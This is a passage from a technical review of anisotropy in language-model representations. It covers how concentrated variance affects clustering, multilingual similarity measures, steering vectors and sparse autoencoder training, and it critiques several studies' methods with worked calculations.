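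The conflict is easy to see with two classes. Suppose half the points lie around a and half around −a, with a variance of s² in every direction within each class. The covariance matrix of the whole cloud is

Σ = aaᵀ + s²I.

The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is |a|² + s², and all the others are s². As each class shrinks to a point, s approaches 0, the variance becomes concentrated along a, and IsoScore falls to 0.

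But a linear classifier doesn't need such tight classes. The table keeps s = 1 in 768 dimensions and moves the classes apart.

| Distance of each class from the origin | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Silhouette score | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 27.7 | nearly 100% | 0.42 | 0.004 |

In the first row, the cloud is almost isotropic and the classifier is almost always right. The silhouette score is still close to zero because it depends on distances across all 768 directions, while the classifier uses only the direction that separates the classes. Isotropy therefore conflicts much more with tight clusters than with accurate classification.

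With more classes, even the conflict with tight clusters can disappear. Suppose k equally common classes have each shrunk to a point, and the points form a regular simplex (the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron) centred on the origin. The variance is spread evenly over the k − 1 dimensions of the simplex, so

IsoScore = (k − 2)/(d − 1).

In 768 dimensions, the isotropy score is 0 for two classes, 0.01 for ten and 0.13 for a hundred. With 769 classes it is 1, even though every class is a single point and the silhouette score is perfect. The earlier axis-clustering example, with 1,536 tight clusters, is also perfectly isotropic.

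These examples contradict the claim that isotropy and clustering are compatible only when no two points share a label. The error comes from a step that Mickus and colleagues simplify. IsoScore depends on the cosine between the list of variances, V, and a list of ones:

ΣVᵢ / (√d |V|).

They acknowledge dropping the denominator, which leaves only the total variance. This measures how large the cloud is, not how evenly it spreads. Their argument works when there are far fewer classes than dimensions. It does not establish that a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, must have anisotropic hidden states. The very unequal frequencies of those tokens could still concentrate the variance.

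Mickus and colleagues also treated sentence vectors and word2vec vectors as adjustable parameters and trained them together with a linear classifier on four tasks. Over 1,000 steps, silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. The size of these correlations means little, because any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during training will correlate strongly. Their direction does support the argument for tasks with few classes. The experiment did not test on new data, and Mickus and colleagues note that isotropy could still help a model avoid fitting its training classes too closely.

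Their argument may explain part of what Rudman and Eickhoff found, since most of those tasks had only two classes. It does not explain one of the clearest trends, which was for sentence similarity, where the model predicts a graded score rather than a class. Predicting a score takes only one direction in the last layer, so tasks with few outputs may favour concentrated variance whether or not the vectors form clusters.

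### Clustering text

These corrections affect clustering algorithms more than trained classifiers, because clustering algorithms have no labels and usually rely on distances in all directions. In the last row of the table, the two classes are easy to find before whitening. Whitening shrinks the direction between them until it has the same variance as the other 767, and the silhouette score falls from 0.42 to 0.001. The best linear classifier is as accurate as before because it can rescale that direction, but an algorithm such as k-means would be unlikely to find the classes.

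Ait-Saada and Nadif studied whether anisotropy harms the clustering of real text in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (2023). Mickus and colleagues take the result to show that high anisotropy gives good representations for clustering, while Kulkarni and colleagues conclude more cautiously that anisotropy does not harm clustering. Concentrated variance can help, but only if the dominant directions separate the topics. If they reflected text length or word frequency instead, whitening could improve the clusters.

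### Effective rank and performance

Fine-tuning experiments start from models whose geometry is already set. Kulkarni and colleagues instead studied pretraining, using their 108 small language models to ask whether the effective rank of the output embeddings, as a percentage of the maximum, predicts model performance.

Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% among models with 28 million parameters and a loss of about 5, and from 10% to 80% among models with 4 million parameters and a loss of about 6.5. A model's loss on text like its training data predicted its loss on unfamiliar text better than its effective rank did.

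Training settings explain much of this pattern, because they affect rank and loss in different ways:

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | worse in the smallest models, often better in larger ones |
| Higher final learning rate | rises | rises |
| More training tokens | rises | falls |

The last row may partly reflect the same effect as the first. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so models that saw more tokens also had larger batches. The larger batches could have raised the rank, and the additional text could have lowered the loss.

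Kulkarni and colleagues also studied saturation, in which a small model gets worse late in training. Low effective rank had been proposed as the cause, because the two occur together in the smallest Pythia models. They trained a 14-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens with small batches. Its effective rank fell far below that of their other model of this size, but its loss did not get worse. Low rank alone is therefore not enough to cause saturation.

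Among the 4-million-parameter models, those with a lower effective rank lost more accuracy when the researchers compressed their weights to fewer bits. Some models with weak weight decay, and therefore a very low rank, performed well until compression. However, the models with weak weight decay tended to retain the most of their original ability after fine-tuning on Python code.

These models are all small, but the results are still evidence against using effective rank as a target, because a change in training can raise it while making the model worse. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend tuning batch size and weight decay directly, and comparing geometry only between models trained in similar ways.

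### Which uses benefit

Corrections help most when a program compares vectors by angle, with no trained layer before the comparison. A linear layer can make the correction itself, because for any invertible matrix W, it can compute the same outputs from the original vectors x as from the whitened vectors W(x − μ) if its weights and bias are adjusted. Whitening can make such a layer easier to train, but it adds no information, and removing components can only lose information.

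Similarity search and ranking are therefore the tasks most likely to benefit, particularly with encoders not trained for cosine similarity. Mickus and colleagues also cite studies in which isotropic vectors improved document retrieval and multilingual tasks, where removing the differences between languages can bring translations closer together. Standardising coordinates is a simpler option when a few of them dominate the cosine. Contrastively trained encoders have less to gain, and the SICK-R result is a reason to test any correction on labelled pairs before adopting it.

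Nobody has shown that making a pretrained model more isotropic reliably improves classification, translation or summarisation. During pretraining, keeping output embeddings centred prevents some numerical problems with little downside, but the effect of keeping hidden states evenly spread throughout is largely untested in large language models.

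## How does anisotropy mislead interpretability methods?

Anisotropy can mislead researchers even when it doesn't harm the model. A shift shared by all the vectors makes unrelated items look similar, and when a few directions hold most of the variance, they can hide structure in the others.

### Measuring what languages share

Many researchers want to know whether a multilingual model represents a sentence and its translation in the same way. Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of this sharing in their 21 models:

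- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among sentences in one language with the pattern among their translations.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) correlates each coordinate's values on a set of sentences with its values on the translations, then averages the sizes of these correlations.
- The mixture measure keeps the principal components that hold 98% of the variance and fits a Gaussian to each language's tokens. The score is the share of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own.
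- The neighbourhood measure, Interlingual Local Overlap, finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in the full space. It is high when the neighbours come from several other languages.

They then fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it in the other languages. The transfer score is the average result in those languages.

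| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance | Mixture measure | Neighbourhood measure | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The mixture measure distinguishes OPT from Qwen, which the average cosine cannot do. But it gives the same score to XGLM, a multilingual model, and OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English, even though XGLM's transfer score is much closer to BLOOM's than to OPT's.

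To find out why, Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the language from the components that the mixture measure keeps, and from those it discards. In Qwen's middle layers, accuracy was about 10% with the kept components, no better than guessing among ten languages, and 96–99% with the discarded ones. Language identity may not have moved, although they describe it as "relocated" to low-variance directions. If a few massive activations define the top two components, as they probably do in Qwen3-8B, everything else falls outside those components whether or not it has moved.

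The high mixture scores are close to what chance would produce. If the kept components contained no information about language, the ten Gaussians would nearly coincide, and the Gaussian for a token's own language would fit best about one time in ten. The score would then be about 0.9, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.90.

The low scores can also result from how they are computed. A Gaussian fitted to n tokens in p dimensions gives those tokens a higher average log-likelihood than new ones, by roughly p²/(2(n − p)). With 10,000 tokens per language, this advantage is about 930 for OPT's 3,477 components and 175 for XGLM's 1,702. The Gaussian for a token's own language would therefore almost always give it the highest likelihood, even if all ten languages had identical distributions. This calculation assumes that the data are Gaussian and that Holmström and colleagues scored the same tokens they used for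 fitting, as their formulas imply.

The same problem affects their evidence about training. After instruction tuning, the mixture score of BLOOM-560M rose from 0.21 to 0.84. They interpret this as a sign that such tuning can induce sharing, but the number of components also fell from 20 to 2, which could raise the score by itself. The neighbourhood measure's rise from 0.25 to 0.37 is better evidence.

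### Which measures predicted transfer

Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.90 for the neighbourhood measure, 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for the mixture measure and 0.14 for CKA. Holmström and colleagues also tested whether each correlation held within model families, by shuffling transfer scores only among models of the same family. Only the neighbourhood measure's correlation was significant under this test (p = 0.014).

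Concentrated variance is a likelier cause of CKA's failure than the one they give, the direction that all the vectors share. Their explanation cannot be right, because their calculation centres every coordinate first. If one direction holds nearly all the variance in both languages, CKA reduces to a squared correlation between sentences' positions along that direction and their translations' positions. These positions may mostly reflect length, because averaging over tokens dilutes a massive activation at the first token more in longer sentences, and long sentences tend to have long translations.

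ANC avoids both problems because a correlation does not depend on each coordinate's mean or scale. The neighbourhood measure uses cosines only to rank neighbours. A shared component mostly preserves their ranking, and an outlier token affects few neighbourhoods besides its own. Centring the hidden states changed a model's peak score by at most 0.010.

The correlation of 0.90 does not prove that the neighbourhood measure captures shared meaning. The models come from only five families, and diverse training data could improve both sharing and transfer. Tokens that look the same in several languages, such as numerals and names, may also be neighbours. All four measures correlated modestly with vocabulary overlap (about 0.33 to 0.41).

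Anisotropy distorted the measurements here, but it showed no sign of harming the models, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic and transferred best.

### Replacing cosine similarity

Another response to anisotropy is to keep the vectors but change the measure used to compare them. Parupudi tested this on seven datasets of sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or inference, and found that it helped only on encoders with concentrated variance. On those encoders, the best alternative measure raised rank correlation by 0.055, an average relative improvement of 19%. The median improvement was about 15%, and GPT-2 improved by 59%.

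The most successful measure, which gained 0.053 over cosine, replaces each vector's coordinates with their ranks and correlates the ranks. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996, because the first coordinate outweighs the others, but a rank correlation of only 0.2. Manhattan (L1) distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, gained 0.028 over cosine, because it doesn't square the largest difference.

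The geometry predicted these gains better than the training method did. The alternatives helped E5-Mistral, which has concentrated variance even though it was trained with a contrastive objective designed for cosine. They did not help multilingual BERT, which had no such training but spreads its variance well.

Parupudi also removed the top ten principal components from each encoder. On the concentrated encoders, cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives lost 87% of their advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those components carried useful information.

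Unlike cosine, a rank measure depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating all the vectors would spread a dominant direction over every coordinate and remove most of the rank measure's advantage. The gains therefore probably depend on the dominant direction lying near a single axis, as rogue dimensions do. Even with the best alternative measure, the concentrated encoders scored far below the well-spread ones, where cosine averaged 0.602.

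### The causal inner product

A more theoretical argument is that ordinary angles between output embeddings may not be meaningful. A model's predictions depend on the output embeddings eᵢ and the final hidden state h only through the logits eᵢ·h. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every eᵢ with Aeᵢ and every h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh leaves all the logits unchanged but can change the angles between output embeddings. The predictions alone therefore cannot determine those angles.

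In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed choosing the angles according to meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. A causal inner product is one that makes such concepts perpendicular. Their concrete version is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings over the vocabulary. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, this is the same as whitening the output embeddings with Σ^(−1/2) and taking ordinary dot products.

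According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the idea is attractive because it unifies three definitions of a concept's direction: the difference between paired words, the direction a linear classifier uses to detect the concept, and the direction a researcher adds to change it. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that the inner product converts directions among output embeddings into directions among hidden states. For the version above, this conversion is multiplication by Σ⁻¹.

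Whitening has some practical support. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unwhitened output embeddings learned no meaningful features. But this result does not show whether the eigenvectors of Σ matter or whether another rescaling would work as well.

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested this on 17 models and four language pairs. They took a concept's direction in one language, whitened it, rotated it into the other language's space and undid the whitening. The result should point the same way as the concept's direction in the second language. As a control, they kept the eigenvalues of Σ but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones.

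Whitening with the real eigenvectors beat rotation alone in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with random ones did so in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions in general. However, the benefit was tiny, with an average cosine gain of only about 0.001 for either set of eigenvectors.

The test's settings may have prevented a difference between the three methods. The researchers added 0.1 to every eigenvalue of Σ to stabilise the calculation. In Llama-3.2-1B, output embeddings have a length of about 1 and 2,048 coordinates, so the average eigenvalue is only about 0.0005. If the researchers did not rescale the embeddings first, adding 0.1 would make nearly all the eigenvalues about equal. The whitening would then have almost no effect, and all three methods would give similar results. The test therefore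 provides no evidence for the causal directions and only weak evidence against them. It also measures transport between languages, which is not the property that defines the inner product.

### Centring in activation steering

A common shift causes trouble when researchers build a steering vector by averaging the hidden states of texts that show some behaviour. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each hidden state as

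xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ,

where f is the direction of the behaviour, b is the shift common to all text and vᵢ is everything else. Averaging over many texts should cancel the vᵢ but leaves αf + b, where α is the average of the αᵢ. If b is ten times as long as αf and perpendicular to it, the average points within six degrees of b, and adding it to a hidden state mostly adds more of the shift. Jorgensen and colleagues therefore subtract the mean hidden state of a sample of general training text.

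They showed the effect by listing the tokens whose output embeddings had the largest dot products with each vector. Without centring, the top five tokens were the same for GPT-2 XL vectors derived from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and included "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the top tokens included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, and "victorious" and "triumph" for sports.

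Centring also improved vectors meant to make GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, perform a task without examples in the prompt. At layer 15, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English words into French. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors (2024)* also used centring, on the grounds that the shared offset carries no information about the task.

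The improvement did not occur at every layer, and Jorgensen and colleagues found no sign that it was larger in more anisotropic layers. This may be because the dilution depends on the length of b relative to αf, which the average cosine does not measure. Centring also removes only what the behaviour's texts share with general text, so if those texts all have the same style or topic, that style or topic remains in the steering vector.

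Steering vectors built by subtracting one set of hidden states from another, like those of Zeng and colleagues, do not need this step because the subtraction already cancels the shift.

### Centring in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders often waste capacity on "dead" features, which never become active on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace much of this waste to a common shift. Before training, a feature with encoder weights w receives the input

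w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first term is the same for every hidden state x. If it is large and negative, the feature never becomes active, so it receives no gradient and training cannot correct its weights. If it is large and positive, the feature is active for every hidden state.

How many features die depends on γ = |μ|/|σ|, where μ is the mean activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For 100,000 samples of roughly Gaussian data, the expected share of features whose input is never positive is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More features die in a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input.

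Simon and colleagues normalised the hidden states to equal length before computing γ. The average cosine is then γ²/(1 + γ²), so the expected dead features can be calculated from it using their formulas. The last column is for an autoencoder that keeps 64 of 8,192 features.

| Average cosine | γ | Input never positive | Dead in a TopK autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 33% | 98% |
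| 0.999 | 32 | 45% | 99% |

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features whose input was never positive, and 0.89 with the share that never reached the top k. The models included language, vision, protein and genomic networks.

Training can revive dead features, but slowly. The autoencoder's bias could learn to subtract the mean, yet in synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after two million steps. Setting the bias to the centre of the data at the start reduced the initial share of dead features from 83% to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3, which predicts molecular structures. In ESM3, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 features captured 100 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one four times as large. Centring made little difference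 for models with a small γ, such as GPT-2 and Pythia.

In Evo1, a genomic model, four of 4,096 components account for 99% of the variance. Even after centring, 73% of features were still dead at the start, because only features aligned with those few components could rank among the top k. Whitening eliminated these dead features.

### Variance explained and unstable features

Delisle and Tan found that concentrated variance also distorts a common score for centred sparse autoencoders, the share of variance explained. If the top component holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the top component unexplained.

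The other usual score is a feature's importance, which is how much the model's predictions worsen when researchers set the feature to zero. In GPT-2, only 3 of the 50 most important features recurred when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, fewer than would recur among 50 features picked at random.

Delisle and Tan attribute this to the many ways an autoencoder can reconstruct a single dominant direction. One feature can point along it, or dozens of features can each point partly along it while their other components cancel out. TopK training doesn't favor any one of these solutions, so each run produces a different one. When features cancel in this way, zeroing one of them disrupts the cancellation and damages the predictions, which makes that feature look important.

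Their remedy is to remove the top component, train on the rest and add the component back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A small penalty on the size of the coefficients had much the same effect in GPT-2. However, even with the top component removed, only 44–68% of all features in the dictionaries recurred, so the dominant direction explains the instability of the highest-ranked features but not instability in general.

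Whitening is an alternative with a trade-off. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning (2025)* reports that whitening raised accuracy at detecting a concept from a single feature from 0.754 to 0.809 but slightly lowered the variance explained. In Delisle and Tan's test on Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside the top component by 39% but made the total error 2.4 times as large. The total error mostly reflects the top component, so it can rise even when the error in the other components falls.

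### What to report

An analysis that relies on angles or variance should report the length of the mean vector relative to the spread around it, and compare vector lengths across any groups it pools. In the image-and-text model Emu3.5, Zeng and colleagues found that text hidden-state vectors were about 19 times as long as image ones. Without rescaling, the text vectors would have determined most of the pooled mean, so the team scaled every vector to unit length before centring.

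The spectrum of covariance eigenvalues shows whether a few directions could dominate an analysis's result. It is useful to compute the spectrum with and without outlier tokens, since a handful of them can change it completely. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) shows how a dominant direction can distort a test of whether embeddings are sums of separate parts, one for each concept. In a constructed example where they are not, such a direction still produced a high R², the share of variance that these sums explain. Whitening reduced R² to 0.509.

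Reporting results both before and after centring shows how much they depend on the shift. When Holmström and colleagues computed the neighbourhood measure on whole sentences instead of tokens, centring changed the peak score by up to 0.127, more than twelve times the largest change for tokens.

Centring can also hide the property being studied. Diera and colleagues used it to revisit which programming language is most central in code models, after earlier studies had pointed to Go or to relatives of C. They also restricted programs to similar lengths, because in two of their three models a language's similarity to English descriptions had closely tracked program length. They then compared the languages' centred averages by cosine and found no universal centre. But a language at the exact centre would have a centred average of zero, which has no direction, so its cosines would be undefined.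 Distance from the overall mean would be a better test. A search task gives their conclusion firmer support, because no single language stood out as the best intermediary between other programming languages.

Finally, a result needs a random baseline with the same dimension, spectrum and sample size as the data. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that some reports of perpendicular concepts are trivially true in high dimensions. Acharya and colleagues' evidence that concepts lie in low-variance directions also looks weaker when compared with a baseline. Their score was negative in all 17 models, but random directions also score below zero, at −0.16 and −0.17 in the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. The score of −0.185 for classifier directions in Qwen2.5-3B is therefore only slightly below chance.

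Shuffling labels is often the simplest baseline. With shuffled language labels, the mixture measure should give about 0.9 for Qwen3-8B, which has two components, and about 0 for OPT-6.7B, which has 3,477 components. The scores measured with the real labels, 0.90 and 0.03, are almost the same as these baselines.
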